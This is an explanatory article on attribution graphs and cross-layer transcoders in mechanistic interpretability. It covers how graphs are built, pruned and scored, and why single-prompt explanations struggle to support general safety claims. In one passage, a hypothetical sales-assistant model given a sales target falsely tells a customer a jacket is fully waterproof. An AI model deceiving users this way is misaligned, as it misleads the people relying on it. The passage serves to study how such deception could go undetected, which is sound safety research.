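# Attribution graphs and the step from explaining one prompt to explaining all inputs

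## What an attribution graph explains and what a safety claim needs

An attribution graph is a partial map of the steps a language model took to produce one output on one prompt. Researchers at Anthropic published the method in its current form in March 2025, and other groups have since rebuilt it for openly available models. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to describe the computation inside a neural network in terms people can follow.

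Much of the interest in attribution graphs comes from AI safety. Testing a model's answers covers only the questions somebody thought to ask, and a description of the computation behind the answers might cover more. But a graph describes one prompt, while a safety claim such as "this model does not deceive people" is about all prompts. It is an open question whether explanations of single prompts can together establish a general claim, and much of the difficulty is in stating exactly what each explanation shows.

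### Tokens, layers and features

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, special characters) and produces new tokens one at a time. At each token position it holds a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds its result back in. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a probability for each token that could come next.

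The layers come in two types. Attention layers carry information between positions. Each contains several attention heads, and each head computes a set of weights, called its attention pattern, that determine how much a position draws from each earlier one. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work within a single position, using many simple units called neurons.

In some image models, individual neurons respond to one recognizable thing, such as curves or dog snouts. In language models, a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in *Toy Models of Superposition* using networks small enough to examine weight by weight. They trained a tiny network to compress five properties of its input into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five properties were common, the network kept only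 the two most important. When each was rare, it stored more than two, along overlapping directions. Overlap makes one active property look like faint activity in the others, but rare properties seldom occur together, so the network gains more than it loses. If large models do the same, they represent more concepts than they have neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

To undo the mixing, researchers train a second network to imitate part of the first. They give it many units and penalize it for using more than a few at once. These sparse units are the features of an attribution graph, and a feature often corresponds to a concept a person can name. In Anthropic's version, the cross-layer transcoder, the second network imitates the model's MLP layers, and each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. *On the Biology of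 a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Its companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), reports that on average about 235 of those features are active at a given token. The replacement model is the original model with these features substituted for its MLP layers. A circuit is a set of features, or of larger components such as attention heads, together with the connections through which they produce a behaviour.

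### From one circuit per task to one graph per prompt

Earlier circuit research usually looked for one circuit behind a whole task. The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences generated from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time.

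Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output to find the heads responsible. They replaced a head's contribution with what it would have contributed on a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how far the model's preference for the right name fell. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. In its main path, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. They then tested whether the circuit could do the task as well as the full model, whether it contained every component the model uses, and whether it contained idle ones. The circuit did much better than a naive alternative but failed the hardest of these tests.

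A circuit of this kind is based on averages over a dataset, which can blend several mechanisms into one. Later work suggests that this happens even on the Mary-and-John task. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced the circuits for such sentences one at a time in GPT-2 small and two other small models. The circuits fell into distinct clusters, with different mechanisms for picking out the right name. In GPT-2 small, the cluster depended heavily on the order in which the two names appeared. Similarly, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one variant of a task gave a faithful account of another variant in fewer than half of the pairs tested.

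*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared six tasks in five models and found that circuits built from whole attention heads and MLP blocks are consistent within a task but hardly specific to it. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy about as much as removing a different task's circuit. Some sharing across prompts does look meaningful. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that an average of 73% of one class of task-related heads were the same whether the prompt gave examples of a task or instructions for it, and that those heads produced the same outputs in both cases. So a task may have a common mechanism, several mechanisms, or a common core with variations, and we can't tell which from its name.

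Anthropic's two papers avoided the problem by giving up the task as the unit of study. They trace a single prompt, and they trace it through features, partly because large components play too many unrelated roles to be informative. (Two other groups had already drawn per-prompt graphs with simpler transcoders.)

In a small example from Ameisen and colleagues, an 18-layer research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at 65% confidence. The researchers fit a copy of the replacement model to this prompt, fixing the attention patterns at the values they took there and adding a correction for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They then discard the weaker connections and group similar features by hand. The resulting graph has the words of the prompt at the bottom, the answer at the top, and groups of features in between, with arrows showing the direct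 effect of one group on another. One path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general, including football. Another runs from "Michael Jordan" to features about basketball, which make "basketball" more likely and "football" less likely. A few arrows go straight to the output.

An attribution graph is a record of one run of a model. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call such graphs "execution traces" in a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 without directly showing how it adds two numbers in general.

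### Five scopes of a claim

The scope of a claim is the set of inputs it is about. Attribution graphs add a complication because they describe a substitute for the model. The Michael Jordan example can support claims of five scopes, from least to most ambitious.

| Scope | Example of a claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The replacement model on this prompt | In the replacement model, the "Michael Jordan" features raise the basketball features | A mistake in computing the graph |
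| The model itself on this prompt | The same step takes place in the original model | Suppressing the "Michael Jordan" features in the original model leaves the basketball features as they were |
| A stated prompt family | The step from athlete to sport takes place for each of 200 listed athletes, in this same sentence | One listed athlete whose sport the model reaches by another route |
| The inputs met in use | The step takes place when users ask about athletes in their own words | Real conversations in which it does not |
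| Every possible input | The step takes place on any text that leads the model to name an athlete's sport | A single text, however contrived, on which it does not |

The first two rows concern the same prompt but different systems. The graph directly supports the first claim. It provides a hypothesis for the second, which researchers test by changing features inside the original model and observing the effects. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "Michael Jordan" features, "basketball" became a much weaker answer, while the general "sport" features changed comparatively little, as one would expect if the two were on separate paths.

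From the second row down, every claim is about the model itself, and the range of inputs grows with each row. A researcher can write down and work through the prompts in a prompt family, or at least sample them by a known rule. Nobody can list in advance the inputs a model will receive in use, but researchers can sample them and estimate how often a mechanism appears, provided future use resembles past use. Sampling helps little with claims about every possible input, because a failure may be too rare to appear in any reasonable sample, and an adversary can still search for it.

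### Showing a mechanism and excluding the others

Scope is only half of the matter. Two claims about the same prompt can differ enormously in what it takes to establish them.

One good case is enough to support the claim that a mechanism operates on a particular prompt. If a graph contains a path from "Michael Jordan" to "basketball", and the original model responds to interventions as the path predicts, there is good reason to believe that the path contributes to the answer. Even if the graph leaves much of the computation unexplained, that does little to weaken the claim.

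Showing that no other mechanism produces this behaviour requires an account of the whole computation, because any part left out could contain another route to the same answer. This is hard even for one short prompt. Two main paths lead to the answer "basketball", and Lindsey and colleagues describe parallel mechanisms as "the rule, not the exception" across the prompts they examined.

The difficulty remains even with interventions. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads that do not normally copy the name began copying it. Someone who studied only the undisturbed model would have missed these backup heads, and someone who disabled the main heads and saw that the answer was still right could have wrongly concluded that the main heads had never mattered.

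Widening the range of inputs makes it easier to establish that a mechanism operates on at least one of them, but harder to establish that it operates on none.

Consider the claim "the model never deceives its user". Suppose a shop uses a language model as a sales assistant. A customer asks whether a jacket is waterproof, the model truthfully answers that it is not, and a graph traces the answer back to the product description. This is decent evidence that an honest mechanism operated on that prompt, but not that it would operate if the shop's instructions mentioned a sales target. A mechanism that was inactive on the first prompt might then produce the answer "yes, fully waterproof". The first graph would not show this mechanism, since by default a graph displays only the features that were active on its own prompt. A thousand more graphs of honest answers would likewise omit any mechanism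 that was inactive on all of those prompts.

The word "never" extends the claim to every possible input. The claim is also not limited to a particular mechanism of deception, so it has to exclude all of them, including those nobody has thought of.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers recognized this well before they had attribution graphs. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives "a model will never lie" as an example of a safety claim one would like to be able to make. Olah notes that machine learning normally considers averages over a distribution of inputs, whereas the worry for safety is the worst case and inputs unlike those in training. He sees one way the problem might be easier, which is that perhaps only "deliberate" failures matter, but he says it is very unclear how to capture that notion.

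Elhage and colleagues had earlier suggested that ruling something out would require a complete list of a model's features, so that one could make statements about all of them. They also warned against the most tempting of these statements, that a model contains no feature for deception. A model that represents the world has to represent deception too, for example to follow the plot of a crime novel. A better claim would be that the deception features play no part in certain circuits, which would require knowing how features are connected as well as having the complete list.

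There is some hope that small findings could build up to large ones. Olah repeats an argument from 2020 that statements about circuits are much narrower than statements about a model's behaviour, but that with enough effort the broader statements might be broken down into the narrower ones. He calls the essay's ideas extremely speculative, and the 2025 papers do not claim to have carried out the programme. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs", meaning evidence that particular mechanisms operate in particular contexts. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they cannot guarantee it. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from among those successes. They also say that the gaps in understanding are still "unacceptably large" for guaranteeing that a powerful model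 is aligned, and that a search with these methods that found no problem would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

For Ameisen and colleagues, the "North Star" of circuit research is a description whose units are interpretable on every input and whose connections hold on every input. They say their own work falls short of this because an attribution graph is valid only locally.

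## Building a graph for one prompt

To build attribution graphs for a model, researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on it. This step takes the most compute, but they do it only once and then repeat the remaining steps for each prompt. This section describes the procedure Ameisen and colleagues use, which the main open-source tools also follow.

### Training the transcoder

A CLT has one layer of features for each MLP layer of the model. Take a single token position, and let x(ℓ) be the residual stream there at layer ℓ. An encoder matrix E(ℓ) turns it into feature activations:

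a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

Each row of E(ℓ) is the encoder vector of one feature. The dot product of that vector with the residual stream is the feature's pre-activation, which is large when the stream contains the pattern the feature responds to. JumpReLU leaves the pre-activation unchanged if it is above a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise, so nearly all features are off at any given token.

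Now let y(ℓ) be the output of the original MLP at layer ℓ. The CLT's estimate of that output, ŷ(ℓ), adds up the contributions of the features in layer ℓ and in every layer before it:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

The D's are decoder matrices. A feature in layer 3 has one decoder vector for its contribution to layer 3, another for layer 4, and so on up to the last layer. A per-layer transcoder, the simpler alternative, keeps only the final term, so each feature contributes only to its own layer.

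Training looks for the encoders and decoders that minimize the sum of two losses:

Reconstruction loss = sum over all layers of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

Sparsity loss = λ × sum over all features of tanh( c × ‖dᵢ‖ × aᵢ )

The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the estimated and true MLP outputs. In the sparsity loss, aᵢ is the activation of feature i, ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all its decoder vectors, and λ and c are constants the researchers choose. Because tanh rises steeply from zero and levels off at one, the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features, regardless of their strength. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every activation and enlarging the decoders to compensate.

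Neither loss measures whether a feature makes sense to a person or whether the CLT gets from x to y the way the MLP does. Sparsity is a stand-in for interpretability, and Ameisen and colleagues aimed for at most a few hundred active features per token because graphs at that level looked interpretable to them. Having to match every layer's output, not only the model's final answer, should make it less likely that the CLT uses a different method, but doesn't rule it out.

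### From the replacement model to the local replacement model

The replacement model runs its attention layers as usual but uses the CLT's estimates as its MLP outputs. Each estimate is slightly off, so the next layer's features receive a slightly wrong residual stream, unlike the ones they were trained on. These errors build up from layer to layer, and the replacement model often gives a different answer from the original model.

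A graph is of little use if it explains an output the original model didn't give, so the researchers build a local replacement model that matches the original model's output on the chosen prompt. They first run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the denominators it uses to normalize the residual stream, and every MLP output. They then freeze the replacement model's attention patterns and denominators at the recorded values. They also add an error term at each layer and token position, equal to the true MLP output minus the CLT's estimate.

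On this prompt, every activation and output probability of the local replacement model equals that of the original model by construction, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right. If a CLT's features never activated, its estimates would all be zero and the error terms would equal the complete MLP outputs. The local replacement model would still match the original exactly, although the features would explain nothing. A good CLT leaves less of the MLP outputs to the error terms than this one does, and its local replacement model may also respond differently when someone perturbs the computation.

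Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point (here, the prompt) and can diverge from it elsewhere.

### Nodes and edges

The graph has four kinds of nodes: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms, and the candidate next tokens at the output. A feature active at two token positions has two nodes. Claude 3.5 Haiku averages 235 active features per token, so a 20-token prompt yields about 4,700 feature nodes.

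An edge measures the direct effect of one node on another. For a source feature s and a target feature t,

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the weight of all the direct routes between the two. That weight is itself a sum, over every layer ℓ from the source's own layer up to the one just before the target's:

w(s→t) = sum over ℓ of dₛ(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) eₜ

Here dₛ(ℓ) is the source's decoder vector for layer ℓ, and eₜ is the target's encoder vector. J(ℓ) is a matrix that describes how a change in the residual stream at the source's position and layer ℓ affects the residual stream at the target's position and layer. It covers every path made up only of steps along the residual stream and through attention heads. A step along the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged. A step through a head multiplies it by the head's fixed matrix and by the attention weight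 between the two positions on this prompt. J(ℓ) leaves out paths through other features, because the graph shows them as two or more edges in a row.

With the attention patterns frozen, a feature's pre-activation equals the sum of its incoming edges, plus a constant if the transcoder has bias terms. The residual stream at any point is the sum of the token's embedding and everything the layers have added since. In the local replacement model, each MLP adds a sum of feature contributions and an error term. Because the attention weights are held constant, each attention layer adds a fixed mixture of earlier residual streams, which are sums of the same kind. The residual stream is therefore one long sum of contributions from tokens, features and error terms. The target feature's encoder takes a dot product with that sum, which equals the sum of its dot products with each contribution. The feature's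 threshold applies only after this addition. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) also writes the pre-activation as a sum of incoming edges, for per-layer transcoders in a model that takes both images and text.

If the attention patterns were not frozen, a token could affect a target both by supplying content and by changing where heads attend, and there would be no unique way to divide the effect into separate contributions. Because they are frozen, the graph shows what a head carried from one position to another but not why it attended to the first position.

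A single backward pass from the target's encoder through the model gives all the edges into that target. The computation needed to build a graph therefore grows with the number of active features. For long prompts, the software starts at the output and processes only the most influential features.

### A worked example on two prompts

Suppose a target feature T has three inputs.

S1 is a feature at the same token position, with an activation of 2.0. Its route to T along the residual stream has a weight of 0.6, so the edge is 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2.

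S2 is a feature at an earlier position with an activation of 1.0. It reaches T through one attention head. The route from S2's decoder through the head's matrix to T's encoder has a weight of 1.0, and T's position attends to S2's position with a weight of 0.5. Multiplying the activation, the attention weight and the route's weight gives an edge of 1.0 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5.

An error node adds 0.3, so the pre-activation of T is 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.0. Someone reading the graph would attribute 60% of it to S1.

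On a second prompt, let S1, S2 and the error term have the same values as before, but let the head attend to S2's position with a weight of 0.1.

| Input to T | Edge, first prompt | Share | Edge, second prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1.2 | 60% | 1.2 | 75% |
| S2, through the head | 0.5 | 25% | 0.1 | 6% |
| Error node | 0.3 | 15% | 0.3 | 19% |
| Pre-activation of T | 2.0 | | 1.6 | |

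S2 has gone from a substantial cause to a marginal one. S1's share has risen although its edge is unchanged. If T's threshold were 1.8, T would be off on the second prompt and would not appear in the graph. The weights of the model and the transcoder are the same for both prompts. The whole difference comes from an attention weight, which is an input to the graph that the graph does not explain.

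On both prompts, S2 raises T to the extent that this head attends from T's position to S2's, but neither graph shows that condition. Someone who had only the first graph might conclude that "S2 activates T", which is barely true on the second prompt. A real edge often sums over many heads and chains of heads, each with its own attention weights, so its condition would be much harder to write down.

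Much of the machinery does stay the same from one prompt to the next:

| Part | Fixed across prompts | Recomputed for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Encoder and decoder vectors, thresholds | Which features are active, and how strongly |
| Attention | The matrix each head applies to what it carries | How much each position draws from each earlier one |
| Normalization | The model's learned scaling weights | The denominators |
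| Error terms | Nothing | The whole term, at every layer and position |
| Edges | The weight of a route that stays in the residual stream, apart from normalization | Every edge, since each source's activation or error term enters into it |

The weight in the last row, which involves no attention, is the natural starting point for connections that do not depend on the prompt.

### Influence and pruning

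Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide which to show, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node affects the output through all direct and indirect paths.

They first replace every edge by its absolute value and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. An entry of A is the share of the target's direct input that comes from the source. Multiplying A by itself gives the strength of all two-step routes, A³ gives the three-step routes, and so on. The total over routes of every length is

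B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series comes to an end because edges only run forward through the layers, so no route can be longer than the network is deep. The formula on the right gives the same total without computing the powers one by one. To find a node's influence on the output, the researchers read off its entries in the rows of B that belong to the candidate next tokens, and average them according to each token's probability.

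Suppose the worked example has a single output token, which gets 70% of its input from T, 20% directly from S1, and 10% from a second error node. We ignore the inputs to S1 and S2. T then has an influence of 0.70. S1 contributes 0.20 directly and 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 through T, for a total influence of 0.62. S2 has an influence of 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.175, the error node that feeds T has 0.105, and the second error node has 0.10.

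The pruning rule ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones as long as their combined share stays within 80% of the total. In the example, the influences sum to 1.70. T and S1 together make up 78%, and adding S2 would make it 88%, so the rule drops S2, even though S2 supplied a quarter of T's input. A second round prunes the edges. It scores each edge by multiplying the edge's share of the target's input by the target's influence, then keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total score.

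With these settings the number of nodes typically falls about 10-fold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Completeness falls by about 20%. Completeness is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph traces to features or tokens and not to errors, and after pruning, the discarded nodes count as errors too. Ameisen and colleagues show the trade-off on one prompt, in which their 18-layer model completes the acronym for "The International Advanced Security Group":

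| Share of influence kept | Nodes in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers call their choice of pruning thresholds arbitrary, a compromise between keeping the important paths and keeping the graph readable. Two people could publish quite different graphs of the same run without either making a mistake. So if a feature is missing from a published graph, that is weak evidence that it played no part.

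Because influence scores use absolute values, they also omit direction. If one input pushes a feature up by 3.0 and another pushes it down by 2.9, each counts for about half of the influence, although together they barely move the feature. This is reasonable for finding what took part in a computation, but only the signed edges show whether an input raised or lowered the feature.

Pruned graphs often still contain hundreds of nodes, and researchers do the last step by hand. They look at texts on which each feature is active, label the feature, and group features with similar roles into supernodes. In a graph for the made-up "National Digital Analytics Group", which the model abbreviates to "NDAG", three different features respond to the word "digital" in various spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters on this prompt, so researchers group the three features into one supernode.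 On a prompt about digital cameras, the same grouping might hide an important distinction. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed, so the supernodes in a published diagram depend partly on someone's judgment about one prompt.

### Choosing the units

The same steps work with per-layer transcoders or the model's own neurons in place of a CLT, but the choice affects what the graph looks like.

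CLTs give shorter paths than per-layer transcoders. A model often copies the same information forward through many layers, amplifying it each time, and a per-layer transcoder needs a new feature for every repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the CLT graph collapses into features at layer 1. For another analogy prompt about capitals, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Short paths are easier to read, but the shortcut may not exist in the model. In the Copenhagen example, the longer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in turn. If the original model does this too, the CLT graph omits a real part of the mechanism.

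Neurons can be used without training anything, but in Ameisen and colleagues' comparisons they did substantially worse than either kind of transcoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons underestimated neurons, often because they used the output of the MLP, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Taking each neuron's activation before the mixing gave circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better way of scoring importance as well, some 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were nearly enough to reproduce how the model matches verbs to singular or plural subjects, about as few units as with learned features. A neuron graph also requires freezing the neurons' own nonlinearity, because there is no transcoder to bridge it, but it has no reconstruction error, since the neurons are the model's actual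 parts.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoders on a single grammatical task, using sentences built from templates. Sparse autoencoders are trained to reproduce a layer's activations, not to imitate its computation. Ameisen and colleagues compared neurons with transcoders on varied text.

The newest comparison suggests that transcoder features and neurons overlap. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 openly available transcoders and found many features that are close copies of individual neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. These copies generally account for around half of all feature activity in the later layers. For all but one of the transcoders, they also make up at least 40% of the attribution graph nodes in the last third of the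 layers.

The remaining features are more worrying for anyone who wants to generalize from a graph, because few of them reappear when a transcoder is retrained. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders from different random starting points and looked for features that recurred. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, some 30% had a strong match in another run. In a dictionary of a million, only about 2% did, and they accounted for 14% of the activity. Most of the recurring features were the neuron copies. A second research group that repeated the training might therefore get a graph of the same prompt with largely different nodes. The other features are still useful, because transcoders were much better than neurons at picking out specific two-word phrases. The best-matching feature responded to the phrase 76% of the time, while neurons almost never did. But a claim that rests on one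 feature is safer if that feature reappears after retraining.

A larger dictionary reconstructs the model better, but its features tend to become narrower. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and searched for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Each feature responded to only some of the prompts, and features seemed less general in larger CLTs. An apparently single step, "say 'during'", can therefore involve different nodes on different prompts. Manual supernodes hide this in a single graph, but they make it harder to check whether two graphs show the same mechanism.

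### Costs and open tools

The main expense of a CLT is its decoders. Since each feature needs a separate decoder vector for every later layer, a CLT has about half as many times more decoder weights as the model has layers, compared with per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. For an 18-layer model that is a factor of nine. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs are still at least comparable for the money, because they need fewer features to reach the same quality. They give two estimates for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google:

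| Model | Features | Training tokens | Computation (floating-point operations) | Time on one H100 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | about 210 hours |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | about 3,844 hours |

The larger model has 4.5 times the parameters but needs an estimated 18 times the compute, because the estimate also assumes more features and more text. A university group could pay for the smaller model's run but might struggle to pay for the larger one's. Small replications need much less compute than either. For example, the GPT-2 small CLTs in Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used 100 million tokens.

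In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) provide an open library for this training step. They trained a CLT with about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B on 300 million tokens, in 17 hours on a machine with eight H100s. Storage was as much of an obstacle as computation, because training reads the recorded activations of every layer, which took up about 20 terabytes even for this small model. Compression reduced that to about 4 terabytes but lost some precision. The library splits the features across GPUs so that the CLT doesn't have to fit on one, and it includes tools for labelling features automatically. EleutherAI's *clt-training* is another option, meant for people with few GPUs, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*.

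Most users download existing transcoders instead of training their own, and compute graphs with the *circuit-tracer* library. Two members of Anthropic's fellowship programme developed the library, which Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). It can compute a graph, prune it, display it for annotation, and intervene on its features (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, *circuit-tracer*, 2025). By default it traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those already make up 95% of the probability. Because transcoders are often much larger than the model they imitate, the library keeps the decoders on disk until it needs them, and a GPU with 15 gigabytes of memory is enough for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

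The list of supported models has since grown. According to its PyPI page, *circuit-tracer* 0.5.0 works with Gemma 2 (2B), Gemma 3 (up to 27B), Qwen-3 (up to 14B), Llama 3.2 (1B) and GPT-OSS (20B), an open model from OpenAI. Only Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS have CLTs. All the Qwen-3 and Gemma 3 models have per-layer transcoders instead, so the choice between the two often depends on what someone has already trained. By default, this version keeps at most 7,500 feature nodes and uses the 80% and 98% pruning thresholds given above. The PyPI package comes from a different repository than the one listed for citation.

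The website Neuronpedia lets people make graphs for some of these models without writing code. It now also offers a tool from the research group OpenMOSS that adds attention to the graph, including why a head attends where it does. In the worked example, the tool would trace the drop from 0.5 to 0.1 back to its causes.

All these tools still analyze one prompt at a time. Hanna and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to combine several graphs into a coherent mechanism for a task, and that doing so may first require automating the labelling and grouping that people now do by hand.

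## Measuring what the graph leaves unexplained

Before combining graphs of many prompts, it helps to know how much of the computation on each prompt its graph covers. The transcoder fails to reproduce part of every MLP's output, and researchers can measure this error. The graph also takes attention patterns as given and omits features that were off, but the usual scores don't measure either gap.

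### Where the tracing stops

The graph has an error node at each layer and token position for the part of the MLP output that the CLT fails to reproduce. Error nodes have outgoing edges, like features, but no incoming ones. In the words of Ameisen and colleagues, they "pop out of nowhere". A feature's pre-activation can be divided among earlier nodes because it is a sum of their contributions. An error vector is the difference between the MLP's output and the CLT's reconstruction, and it can't be divided this way because it depends on the original MLP, the nonlinear function of the whole residual stream that the CLT was meant to make readable.

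Suppose a transcoder had no features for Michael Jordan. The basketball features would still be active, because the local replacement model reproduces every activation. But much of their input would come from error nodes at the word "Jordan", so the graph would show that something at that word mattered without showing what it was.

### Completeness and replacement

Ameisen and colleagues score a graph in two ways. Both scores use the rescaled edges from the pruning step, where the inputs to each node are absolute values that sum to 1. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write out the definitions for a graph with a single output token t:

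Completeness = sum over nodes v of B(t,v) × f(v), divided by the sum over nodes v of B(t,v)

Replacement = sum over prompt tokens e of B(t,e)

Here B(t,v) is the total influence of node v on the output, and f(v) is the share of v's direct input that comes from tokens and features rather than error nodes. The completeness sums run over the features and the output, which has a weight of 1. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that the graph accounts for, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

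The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from prompt tokens rather than error nodes, measured over whole paths through the graph. Every path traced back from the output ends at either a prompt token or an error node, so the two shares add up to 1.

The completeness and replacement scores can be far apart. Suppose a token feeds feature A, A feeds feature B, and B feeds the output, with each step supplying 85% of the next node's input and an error node supplying the other 15%. Completeness is 0.85 because 85% of every node's input is accounted for. But the replacement score is only 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.61, the share of influence that traces back to the token. Of the rest, 0.15 enters at the output, 0.13 at B and 0.11 at A. With five such steps the replacement score would be 0.44, and with ten it would be 0.20, while completeness would stay at 0.85.

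A graph published by Ameisen and colleagues has similar scores. Their 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", and the graph built with a cross-layer transcoder has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, the scores are 0.78 and 0.37. All four scores are for this one prompt. The researchers also scored 260 prompts and found that switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders helped more than any other change in method, while adding features gave large but diminishing returns.

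Path length seems to explain most of the difference between the CLT's replacement score of 0.61 and the per-layer score of 0.37, since the individual steps are about equally complete (0.80 and 0.78). As a rough check, 0.80 raised to the power 2.3, the CLT's average path length on the analogy prompt about capitals, is 0.60, and 0.78 raised to the power 3.7, the per-layer average, is 0.40. Both are close to the reported scores. If some of the CLT's shortcuts don't exist in the original model, part of its higher replacement score comes from showing the computation as shorter than it is.

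A graph can also score high without anyone understanding it. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that a graph built from all of a model's own neurons has a replacement score of 1.0. Such a graph would have far too many nodes to read. The scores are informative only alongside the number of active features and some evidence that people can interpret those features.

### How large the errors are

The published figures come from different models and different text, so they are not a ranking:

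| Model | Features in the CLT | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model (Ameisen and colleagues) | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Ameisen and colleagues) | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (Zhuo and colleagues) | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.1% |

The errors are normalized by how much there was to reconstruct and averaged over layers. For Qwen, the figure is the share of the variance in MLP outputs that the CLT does not explain.

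To measure how often these errors change the answer, Ameisen and colleagues checked whether the full replacement model for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original. The two models matched on 50% of prompts. The researchers filtered out trivial cases by keeping only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary text.

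Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a much looser measure, since it rests on their own judgment, and they say it is hard to quantify precisely. It also reflects every way a graph can fail, including those that reconstruction error doesn't capture.

Zhuo and colleagues report that their CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base has an average completeness of 0.902 and an average replacement score of 0.617 over 100 prompts. In a single chain where each step had that completeness, the replacement score would fall to 0.617 after between four and five steps. Their main change was to fix the total number of active features per token and let training determine how they are divided among the layers. Their CLT improved slightly on one with the older JumpReLU design, which left 32.2% of the variance unexplained and had a replacement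 score of 0.589 despite using 452 active features per token.

The unexplained share varies widely around the average from layer to layer. When Zhuo and colleagues allowed exactly ten active features in every layer, it was 5–12% in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last. Their better method reduced the error in those middle layers by less than two percentage points. Ameisen and colleagues find that middle-layer features tend to be more abstract, while early features mostly respond to particular words and late ones mostly promote particular words. The reconstruction is therefore worst roughly where one would look for something like a judgment or a plan.

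Making the dictionary larger reduces the unexplained variance slowly. In Zhuo and colleagues' experiments, each doubling of the number of features reduced it by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features. But they tested only a fourfold range of sizes, and there is some reason to think the trend would not continue.

### "Dark matter"

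Researchers call the unreconstructed part of a model's activity "dark matter". If it consisted only of concepts that the dictionary was too small to include, a large enough dictionary would remove it. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether this is true of sparse autoencoders, which are related to transcoders and reconstruct a layer's activations.

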